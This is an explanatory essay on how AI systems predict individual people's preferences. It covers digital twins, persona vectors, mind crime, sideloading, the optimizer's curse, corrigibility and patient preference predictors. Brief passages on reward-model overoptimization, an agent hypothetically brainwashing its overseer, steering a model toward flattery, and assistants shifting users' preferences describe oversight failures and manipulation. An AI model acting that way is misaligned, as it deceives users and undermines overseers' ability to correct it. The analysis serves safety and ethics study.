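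The bound also doesn't count knowledge about people in general, which a language model has in large amounts. A predictor has to know a lot about families to infer anything from a short sentence like "She kept her grandfather's watch." The bound is also a minimum, so a practical predictor may need far more information, or a lot of computation to use the information it has.

### What language models represent about people

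Researchers can look for information about people in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. They can train a *probe*, a small program that reads a particular fact from the activations. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented the positions of the pieces. When the experimenters changed this representation, the model's predictions changed to match.

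In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained probes to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations during a conversation. When they altered these representations, the chatbot answered as if it were talking to a different kind of user, which shows that the model was using this information as well as storing it. All four attributes are demographic, so they belong at the second level of the table.

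Models can also represent what a character in a story believes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, and one may not see what the other has done. They found that a version of Llama 3 internally labels each character, container and drink, and later uses the labels to retrieve what a character believes a container holds. Tracking beliefs in this way is a small part of a causal account. But the stories state what happened, whereas Ana's record rarely states what she believes about anything related to the piano.

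Other work studies the character that the model itself plays. In the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues had models answer questions with and without a trait such as flattery, and calculated the difference in their average activations. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it flatter people more. In the 2026 paper *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three models as they played 275 kinds of character. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that the models play by default.

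A digital twin of Ana might therefore be mostly a mixture of general character types, with some details from her record. That would fit the finding that digital twins resemble one another too much, but none of these experiments compared a model's representation of a real individual with that individual. Richens and colleagues point out that when a trained probe finds information, it can be unclear whether the information was in the model, in the probe, or partly in each. A model may also represent a fact about someone without ever using it to predict their answers.

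### Models that might be people

In his December 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky warns that an AI trying to model the world might form models of people that are themselves people, though not necessarily the same people as the originals. Nick Bostrom discusses this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as *mind crime*, meaning moral harm that happens inside an AI's computations.

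Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI trying to predict a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. The AI might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him. If running a hypothesis about a suffering Fred creates someone who suffers, the AI causes suffering on an enormous scale. When new evidence rules a hypothesis out, the AI stops running it, which might amount to killing someone.

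This argument depends on two disputable claims: that the AI would predict Fred by running something organised like his mind, and that running such a program could create a conscious being.

An AI might never simulate Fred as a complete person. It could work with probabilities for his possible moods and beliefs without combining them into one particular man, and many questions about him need only a few bits of information. But some standard prediction methods run many simulations of a system, and an AI might use them for people if they gave the best predictions. It would have the most reason to do so for questions that involve long reflection. Christiano's Hugh, with his assistants and very long periods of thought, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity are much harder to predict from a summary than Ana's yes-or-no answer about a piano.

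Philosophers disagree about the second claim. John Searle argued that simulating a mind on a computer does not create a mind, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Functionalists, who think that a system has a mind if it is organised in the right way, reply that some simulations do what the original does. For example, a simulated calculator really does add. Even a functionalist can deny that Block's machine is conscious, because it gives the right answers but its organisation is nothing like a person's.

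Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model matters morally. A huge lookup table of answers could predict a person perfectly without feeling anything, and a crude simulation could suffer even if its predictions were wrong. Making a model less faithful to a particular person therefore doesn't guarantee that it is morally safe to run and delete. Whether a language model is itself conscious is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whom it is predicting.

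Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard, the *nonperson predicate*, is a test that identifies programs that are definitely not people. It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, as long as it never clears a program that is a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this standard but be useless. The hard part is clearing programs complex enough to model humans acceptably. A commenter, butnaru, adds that examining a program mustn't itself be mind crime, as it might be if the test had to run the program. Nobody has such a test, and designing one would require some progress in understanding what makes a system conscious.

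### Sideloading

Some people want to create a detailed model of a person on purpose. *Sideloading* means reconstructing someone from what they say, write and do, without copying their brain. Greg Egan's 2010 novel *Zendegi* popularised the word, although the process in the novel also uses brain scans. Alexey Turchin and Roman Sitelew use it for a model of a living person that improves through that person's feedback. They build these models, called sideloads, by giving a language model a book-length prompt describing the person's personality and memories.

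This is technically close to making a digital twin, but a twin only has to give the right answers, while some supporters of sideloading also hope to preserve something of the person. A sideload of Ana could tell her stories in her own phrases and convince her friends, yet still be wrong about the piano. Held-out questions would therefore test its predictions better than asking whether her friends recognise her. Even perfect scores wouldn't show that the sideload thought as she does, for the reason Block gave.

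Feedback may help, but it can also introduce errors. Ana might correct answers that are accurate but unflattering, which would make the sideload more like the person she thinks she is. She also can't correct answers she doesn't see. When someone has died, relatives may have to supply the corrections, and they would judge the answers against the person as they knew them.

### Consent to being modelled

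Building or using a model of someone can wrong them even if the model has no chance of being conscious. Suppose Ana lets her assistant read her email so that it can reply to her relatives. The same messages could support a model that predicts her health, her politics or how she would vote at work. She agreed to share the messages but may never have considered these predictions, and a model can answer questions that she would have refused to answer. For example, a dealer buying her piano could use it to estimate the lowest price she would accept.

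Language models can make such inferences without an interview. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess facts about Reddit commenters, such as where they lived and how much they earned. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time. People choose to make their comments public, but they may not realise how much a patient reader could work out from them.

Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If a model contains 531 bits about Ana's answers, someone who had enough of those answers from another source could use them to work out that the model describes her. Privacy therefore conflicts with individual accuracy, because whatever distinguishes Ana's predictions from everyone else's also helps to identify her.

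Ana can't entirely opt out. Researchers can use other people's data to learn how age or politics relates to attachment to heirlooms, then apply the result to her if they know a few facts about her. Ana and her cousin also have each other's messages in their inboxes, so if one consents to a detailed model, it exposes information about the other. If Ana later changes her mind, deleting a prompt is easy, but removing her influence from a model fine-tuned on her data is much harder.

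A person might reasonably agree to some levels of detail in a model of her and refuse others. An assistant needs information about a few of her habits to predict whether she wants a meeting at eight. It needs far more intimate information to simulate how she would reason about her grandmother's death, and she may not want anyone to run that simulation, even if it would be accurate and useful.

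## Acting on a predicted answer

How accurate a prediction must be before a system acts on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easy it would be to ask the person. If a music app misjudges someone's taste, they lose three minutes, but if an assistant wrongly turns down a family piano on their behalf, the piano goes to a dealer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a version of Peng and colleagues' paper, lists negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the possible uses of digital twins. The harm from a mistake would vary widely among these uses.

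Suppose asking Ana a question costs c, counting the interruption and the delay, and a wrong act costs L in the same units. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average. The assistant should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

If L = 50 and c = 2, acting at p = 0.90 has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5. Asking has a loss of 2, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.97, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, so the assistant should act. The two losses are equal at p = 0.96.

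Park and colleagues' best model predicted 75.2% of survey answers correctly. At that accuracy, acting on a prediction is better than asking only if a mistake would be less than about four times as bad as the inconvenience of asking. The model may therefore be accurate enough for choosing a restaurant, but not for choosing a piano.

The rule assumes that Ana's reply would be right, but she could be wrong because she is tired or hasn't seen the house. If her reply is right with probability a, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − a)L, and the assistant should ask when (a − p)L > c. With a = 0.92 and p = 0.90, the left side is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is less than c = 2, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If the goal is only to learn her present answer, a is 1, because her reply is that answer.

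While Ana is on the plane, the assistant can't ask her, so it has to compare two possible mistakes. Suppose wrongly declining the piano would do 50 units of harm, but wrongly accepting it would do only 10, because she could pass it on to her cousin. If there is a 30% chance that she wants it, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 from accepting and 0.3 × 50 = 15 from declining. The assistant should accept, even though it expects that she would have said no.

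### Calibration

All of this requires a reliable value of p. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers group held-out predictions by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right.

The rule leads to bad decisions when the assistant's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose the assistant is 97% confident on questions where it is right only 85% of the time. It acts, expecting an average loss of 1.5 from mistakes, but the actual average is 7.5. Asking would have reduced the loss by 5.5 per question. Too little confidence does less damage in this example. An assistant that is 90% confident when it is right 97% of the time asks unnecessarily, which adds only 0.5 to the average loss.

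Digital twins could easily produce this sort of overconfidence. In Toubia and colleagues' hypothetical flu epidemic, 96% of the twins took the vaccine, compared with about 55% of the people. An assistant that took the twins' answers to mean a 96% chance that a person would take the vaccine would be just confident enough to act. But it would be wrong about 45% of the time, with an average loss of 22.5.

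A calibrated system can still be of little use. If 70% of people would accept a grandmother's piano, a system that gives everyone a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it would have to ask all of them. A system that had more information about each person might predict some answers with 98% confidence and others with little confidence, and would only have to ask the second group. A system can also be calibrated on average but not for particular groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, so a system that attached the same confidence to everyone's predictions would act wrongly more often for those people.

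Language models were fairly well calibrated on exam questions before they were on predictions about people. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before it was trained to be a chatbot, and that this training weakened the match. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier had models use a persona to judge what a person would prefer and report how certain they were. Agreement with the real people was low overall but rose above 80% on two-option questions where the model reported high certainty. Reported certainty therefore gave some indication of when a model might be misjudging someone. But at 80% accuracy, it makes sense to act without asking only if a mistake would be less than five times as bad as having to ask.

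*SimBench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the spread of answers in a group. It found that chatbot training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. An assistant most needs to notice that it should ask the person when a question divides people. These measurements used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

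### Why the highest-rated option is overrated

Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, picks the action it predicts Hugh would rate highest. Choosing this way introduces an error that testing the predictions one at a time wouldn't reveal.

Suppose Arthur can choose among 100 actions that Hugh would rate equally. Each predicted rating is Hugh's real rating plus a random error, so the action with the highest predicted rating is the one with the largest error. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If Φ(t) is the chance that a single error is below t standard deviations, the chance that all 100 are below t is Φ(t)¹⁰⁰. This chance is one half at about t = 2.46, which is the median of the largest error. The mean is about 2.5 standard deviations.

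If the standard deviation is 0.1 on Hugh's scale from 0 to 1, and he would rate every action 0.6, Arthur expects about 0.85 from the action it picks. Considering more options increases the overestimate. The top pick from ten options is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, from a thousand by 3.2, and from a million by 4.9. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

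When all the actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one Arthur picks, but Arthur might have asked Hugh if it had been less confident in the winner. The curse also does harm when some predictions are less reliable than others, because choosing the highest-rated action favours the ones Arthur understands least. Suppose one familiar action deserves a rating of 0.8 and Arthur rates it accurately, while 100 strange actions each deserve 0.5 but Arthur's ratings of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest-rated strange action gets about 0.88, so Arthur picks it over the familiar one.

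Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and selected replies that scored higher and higher on a small model. The large model's ratings of these replies rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's kept rising. The fall suggests that the small models' errors were especially bad on unusual replies, because independent errors of equal size would make the chosen replies overrated but wouldn't make them worse.

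### Ways to reduce the error

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards the average before choosing. If real ratings have mean μ and variance V, and the errors have variance E, the adjusted estimate is

μ + V / (V + E) × (estimate − μ).

When V and E are equal, this halves each estimate's distance from the average. When all the options are equally good, V is 0, every adjusted estimate equals μ, and the winner's apparent advantage disappears. But the assistant has to know how large its errors are, and it has the least evidence about their size for strange options.

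Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits the search instead. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top 10% by predicted rating. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would be if picked at random from the whole range, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. But it gives up some of the benefit of finding the best action.

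Another approach is to combine several predictors. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas that he endorsed as reasonable, describes combining systems that are each right, say, 80% of the time into one that is right far more often. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of seven such systems would be right 96.7% of the time, just above the 96% that the piano example requires. But seven runs of Ana's twin would all lack the same facts about her, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem with reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Combining several models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the models had some errors in common.

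The FAQ also proposes random audits, in which a more capable overseer occasionally examines an action and the reasons for it in great detail, and penalises the system severely for anything subversive. Audits would help with honest errors too. If Hugh rated a random sample of the actions Arthur had chosen, the gap between his ratings and Arthur's predictions would show how much Arthur had overrated those actions. Testing Arthur on actions picked at random, whether or not Arthur would choose them, would miss most of that gap.

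### Whether a roughly right model is enough

Christiano thinks a system can get many details of a person's preferences wrong and still be safe. As the FAQ quotes him, a system needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He thinks a system that starts with anything close to the right interpretation of what people want will predict that the user wants it to ask what to do and not to manipulate them. If it does both, it can correct its other mistakes.

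Ana's case shows why this is plausible. The assistant may have little idea whether she wants the piano, but it can be almost certain that she would want to be asked before it lets a dealer take a family heirloom. Nearly everyone would, and language models are good at predicting preferences that are so widely shared.

The FAQ accepts that such an assistant would get the finer points of someone's values wrong and that small mistakes could add up to a catastrophe. It replies that people's own small mistakes could do the same, and that the aim is an assistant that doesn't try to cause one. If assistants delegate to other assistants through a hundred layers, the last could have a badly distorted idea of what the user cares about. Christiano therefore wants each layer to be very cautious about whether it is being helpful and to check with the layer above when unsure, rather than rely on the user's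 values being passed down intact. He calls this *corrigibility*. He expects it to have a simple core that a system can learn, and expects a partly corrigible system to want to become more so. These are intuitions, and according to the FAQ he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if they were wrong.

The reply depends heavily on calibration. An assistant that knows Ana wants to be consulted about doubtful cases will still not consult her if it wrongly believes the case is clear. Considering many possible actions creates another problem. Suppose Hugh would rate asking at 0.9, and Arthur predicts this correctly. Arthur also considers 100 other actions that Hugh would rate at 0.7, and its predictions for these are typically off by about 0.1. The highest of these predictions is about 0.95, so Arthur doesn't ask, even though its model of Hugh is roughly right about everything.

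Some defenders of approval-directed agents argue that a worse predictor should make such an agent less useful without turning it against its overseer, because the agent doesn't plan ahead to raise its future ratings. A critic answers that the predictor still has to learn what it means for the overseer to consider something "at length". That may be as hard as working out which of the overseer's actions are mistakes.

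Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has always been sceptical of the methods Christiano proposed for training such agents. He points out that an AI doing a useful amount of work would consider billions or trillions of plans. No human could rate them all, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the human, and he asks what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from the real person's. He also doubts that the substitute could judge plans beyond the person's knowledge. If an AI is inventing a new technology and considers a step its overseer has never heard of, the overseer may have no informed opinion to predict.

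Byrnes still thinks the basic idea may be worth saving, because something like it happens in people. Someone who admires an honest friend may want the friend's approval but refuse to lie to get it. The lie would work, but they imagine the friend disapproving of the plan before they carry it out. Similarly, an AI that judges plans by what it predicts its overseer would think of them now would reject a plan to brainwash the overseer, even if the overseer would praise it afterwards. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this safely. One reader objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it.

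### Predictions that change the preference

A prediction can also become true because the system announced it. Suppose the assistant tells Ana the probability q that she will want the piano, and hearing it makes her chance of saying yes 0.3 + 0.5q. If it announces 30%, her chance becomes 45%, so the prediction is too low. If it then announces 45% to people just like her, their chance becomes 52.5%. Repeated corrections lead to 60%, where the assistant is perfectly calibrated because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But half of that 60% comes from its own announcement. A held-out test wouldn't detect this influence, because researchers don't show participants the predictions.

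Experiments show that predictions influence the people who see them. Dan Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film recommendation site to re-rate films. When the site showed predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered, people's new ratings moved in the same direction. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) showed people random star ratings for songs, presented as predictions of how much they would like each one. People offered to pay more for songs with more stars, even after hearing a sample.

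The dating site OkCupid reported a similar experiment on its users in 2014. It told some pairs with a compatibility score of 30% that their score was 90%. The chance that a first message led to a real conversation rose from 10% to 17%, close to the 20% for pairs who really scored 90% and were told so.

These effects could be brief, and people may adjust what they report without liking the film or song any more. A study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) is more worrying. The researchers secretly altered some of the participants' answers to a political survey and then discussed the answers with them. Many participants accepted the altered answers as their own, and a week later their attitudes were still shifted in that direction. If an assistant confidently told Ana that she had always wanted the piano, she might come to agree.

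The assistant can change her preferences without telling her anything. If it accepts the piano and she grows fond of it, her satisfaction will look like evidence that the prediction was right. If it declines, neither she nor the assistant will ever find out whether she would have loved it. The assistant would learn more by sometimes asking her first, without revealing its guess, and by keeping her real answers separate from its predictions.

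Kanwal and Tran argue that such influence is unavoidable, so designers should decide which kinds are acceptable. They describe an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole group. They propose judging an AI by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether it manipulated people and whether they endorse the changes on reflection. But the AI may also have influenced that reflection. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve when it can change them. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

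### The bank trial

A field trial described in a September 2026 working paper suggests that even weak predictions may be worth acting on when mistakes do little harm. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers from the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School ran two experiments involving about 330,000 of a bank's customers. One offered credit cards, and the other offered to transfer customers' payroll payments. The bank's existing models helped select the customers. Digital twins built from account and spending data then helped choose how to present the offer, and the researchers compared the results with those of the bank's usual messages.

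Credit card acceptances rose by 6% and payroll transfers by 25%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers had accepted under the usual approach, for example, a 6% increase would mean 12 more acceptances per 10,000 customers, and a 25% increase would mean 50 more. The credit card result was only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the twins, because customers in the personalised group received more varied messages, and variety alone might have increased the response. A cleaner trial would send both groups the same range of messages, using the twins to choose each customer's message in one group and assigning messages at random in the other. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

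Even so, the gains are consistent with digital twins' poor scores on surveys. A badly chosen message costs the bank almost nothing, and customers can still refuse the offer. Asking 330,000 people which wording they would like would cost far more. The bank benefits if the twins pick a better message slightly more often than its usual method does, so it doesn't need to be 96% sure of any choice.

A mistake does the bank little harm, but a well-chosen message could harm customers by persuading them to take a card they later regret. The reported results count acceptances, so a regretted card would count as a success. They also don't show whether the twins predicted what customers already wanted or helped the bank find words that made them want the card.

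## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot answer

A doctor treating someone in a permanent coma has to continue or stop treatment without being able to ask what the patient wants. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults couldn't make their own decisions when important ones came up. An advance directive can help by stating beforehand what treatment a person would want or who should decide for them. But most people never write one, and many directives are vague or don't cover the situation that arises.

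*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

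In many countries, the person deciding for S should use a standard called *substituted judgment*. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide it into two steps. The decision-maker first predicts what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to, and then follows that decision. The second step rests on the moral claim that following her hypothetical decision respects her as someone who used to make her own choices.

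One classic text tells families to imagine that the patient miraculously wakes for a few moments and makes the decision herself. This is close to a situated choice, but it also includes part of the informed wish, because the patient would have to understand her prognosis. If she would have been evenly torn, there may be no definite answer, as with Ana.

Substituted judgment applies only when the patient's own instructions don't settle the matter. If nobody knows anything about her wishes or values, doctors and relatives should choose what would benefit her most, which is called the *best-interests standard*.

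### How well relatives predict

The person who decides for a patient is called a surrogate, and is usually a close relative. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. In all 16 studies it covered, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The question is whether the doctor should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

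The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, with 19,526 predictions in total. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

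A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median surrogate accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes studies from the 1990s, so it probably overlaps with the earlier review. Some of its evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is more encouraging. In one study, surrogates who had already talked about preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

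An accuracy of 68% is better than a coin toss, but that is a weak comparison because people largely agree about some of these scenarios. Shalowitz and colleagues therefore compared surrogates with a simple rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

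The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates 78.4%, in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier. The researchers also had to interpret some vague prognoses, such as "unlikely" to recover, before they could apply the rule. Still, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a rule about Americans in general, much as digital twins did no better than the average answer. Surrogates may know things about the patient that the rule leaves out but lose that advantage by making other mistakes.

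### The Patient Preference Predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing the simple rule with a statistical model, the *Patient Preference Predictor*. A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various imagined situations, and would record their age, sex, religion, education, health, general values and relevant experiences. The model would learn from this data how these characteristics relate to treatment choices. When a patient lost the ability to decide, doctors would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want each treatment.

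Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with advanced cancer who develops a chest infection and might go into intensive care. If, say, 80% of similar women in the survey would decline intensive care, the model would estimate about an 80% chance that she would too.

According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler suggested three ways for doctors and surrogates to use the result. They could discuss it, follow it unless the surrogate objects (a weak default), or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values (a strong default).

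Critics objected that respecting a patient means deciding for reasons she would accept. A model might correctly infer that a patient would refuse tube feeding from the fact that most women of her age and background would. But her own reasons for refusing may have nothing to do with her age or background.

### A predictor for one patient

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed the *Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, or P4, in response. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. The simplest version would use her emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with treatment decisions in her health records. Other versions would add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in an app that made her trade, say, a longer life against a more comfortable one. People close to her could also answer questions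 about her. Developers could combine the two kinds of predictor by starting from a model already trained on population surveys.

Developers could give health records more weight than shopping history by training the model on the records more times. Doctors would then describe the situation and ask the model what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how strong and certain the patient's preference would be, and how the patient would want others to make the decision, including how much say the family should have. For S, the population model might predict that she would refuse tube feeding, while the personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

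### Tests so far

In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The nearest published test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used conventional machine learning instead of a language model. Its models used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health, ageing and retirement to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

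The researchers built one model from demographics, another from information that hospital records would probably contain, and a personalised one from richer information about individual preferences. The best accuracy on held-out answers was 70.6%. All three models predicted better than the participants' own partners, but this doesn't show that a model needs to know the individual, because one of them used only demographics. If 70% of the participants wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be almost as accurate as the best model.

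*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 choices it had not seen. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write that models like GPT-4 were about 70% accurate in earlier work, but only for average choices and with data from patients with similar preferences. They consider it unclear whether language models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ.

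*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's NUS Medicine, reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This is the developers' own figure. The system recommends treatments and shows which values led to each recommendation. If participants saw a recommendation before giving their own view, agreement would be easier to achieve than a correct prediction.

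All these tests compare predictions with answers from people who could still answer, mostly about situations they had to imagine. Someone who says today that they would rather die than be paralysed might feel differently once paralysed. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because if people forecast their own preferences badly, a model that learns from their forecasts can score well by reproducing their mistakes.

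People also change their minds when the situation is real. Hannah Jones, a British girl whose case drew press attention in 2008, refused a heart transplant but later accepted one. At 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

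For a patient who never recovers, nobody can check the prediction. A patient who does recover may answer differently than she would have before, because the illness changed her. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data and compare them with what these people say shortly before they lose that ability and, where possible, after they recover. This would be a harder and more relevant test than a survey of healthy people.

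Surrogates' scores have the same weakness. Shalowitz and colleagues think 68% may overstate their accuracy in real decisions, because surrogates in a hospital are under stress and have to absorb difficult medical facts. A predictor that only matched surrogates on imagined cases could therefore be more accurate than surrogates in a hospital, but nobody has shown this.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor has a problem that fine-tuning can't fix. If the patient's record contains evidence of her wishes, the people deciding for her should read that evidence. Otherwise, the model can only use patterns it learned from other people, so it does roughly what the population predictor does, though its predictions appear to reflect the patient's own wishes.

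She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely and permanently paralysed. In one version, Alice had told a close friend in a message a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the prediction would add nothing to the message. It would also leave out useful facts, such as that the message was recent and came from a long, serious conversation.

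In the second version, nothing in Alice's record is relevant to the decision, but the model still answers that she wants to stay on life support. Her family can't tell that the answer has no basis in anything she said. If the model imitates her writing style, they may find the answer even more convincing.

In the third version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. More recently she told a friend she was having doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because Alice expressed it more often. Training more heavily on private messages wouldn't help, since both views appear in private messages from the same period.

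She proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for anything relevant to the decision and quote it with its date, source and context, sorted into evidence for and against the treatment. For Alice, it might find an email saying she wouldn't want to live attached to machines and a message saying she didn't want to leave her children alone. Her family and doctors would decide how to interpret them.

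Marchegiani admits that the retriever also has drawbacks. It could show Alice's family evidence of an affair, or expose what her friends told her in confidence. It also leaves the hardest part of the problem to the relatives when the evidence conflicts. Showing them more evidence may not make their predictions much more accurate, because results are mixed on whether discussing preferences helps.

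### Combining scattered evidence

In a 2026 paper published a month before Marchegiani's, Earp and colleagues respond to an earlier form of her argument. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, had warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that developers can address. How strongly a model reflects the patient's material depends on choices such as how much of the model to adjust and how long to train it. Earp and colleagues want to build the predictor and test it, and they note that Starke and Jox helped to develop the Swiss models.

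Longer training can make a model follow the record more closely, but it can't add evidence that the record lacks. This reply therefore helps only when the record contains evidence about what the patient would want.

They also reply that a language model can give reasons that people can check. For example, it might report that in 1990 John wrote an email about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Relatives could then decide how much weight to give the email. But the retriever would do almost exactly the same thing. And even if the email is real, it may not have produced the prediction. Marchegiani argues that we currently can't reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular item in the patient's record.

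A better answer to the dilemma is that a record can contain partial evidence of the patient's wishes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice would refuse life support, and her messages contain five remarks about independence, illness and her children. None of them settles the matter, but each is twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. If the remarks are independent, together they multiply the odds of refusal by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to about 97%. A relative who read all five might not realise how strong the combined evidence is, so a model that combined them properly would be useful.

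The calculation fails if the remarks aren't independent. If Alice made all five in the week after visiting an uncle on a ventilator, they might provide little more evidence than one remark, and the probability would be only about 67%. A model would need the remarks' dates and context to detect this, and fine-tuning tends to lose that information.

The factor of two also has to be estimated, most obviously from the choices of other people who said similar things. Marchegiani could object that this brings population patterns back in, but relatives also use their general knowledge of people when they interpret a remark. The evidence should be judged by whether it expresses something Alice values. In Marchegiani's own example, a model predicts that a patient would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Even if that correlation were real, it would be a poor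 reason to let her die. A remark about dreading dependence does express something the patient values, even though a model needs other people's data to estimate how much weight to give it.

Some evidence suggests that programs can combine many small clues about one person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave simple programs 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. A small neural network predicted the person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when the person could also remain undecided. Some of that accuracy probably came from preferences most people share, which a network trained on one person also learns. Language models that saw the same 20 choices in their prompts improved little or not at all.

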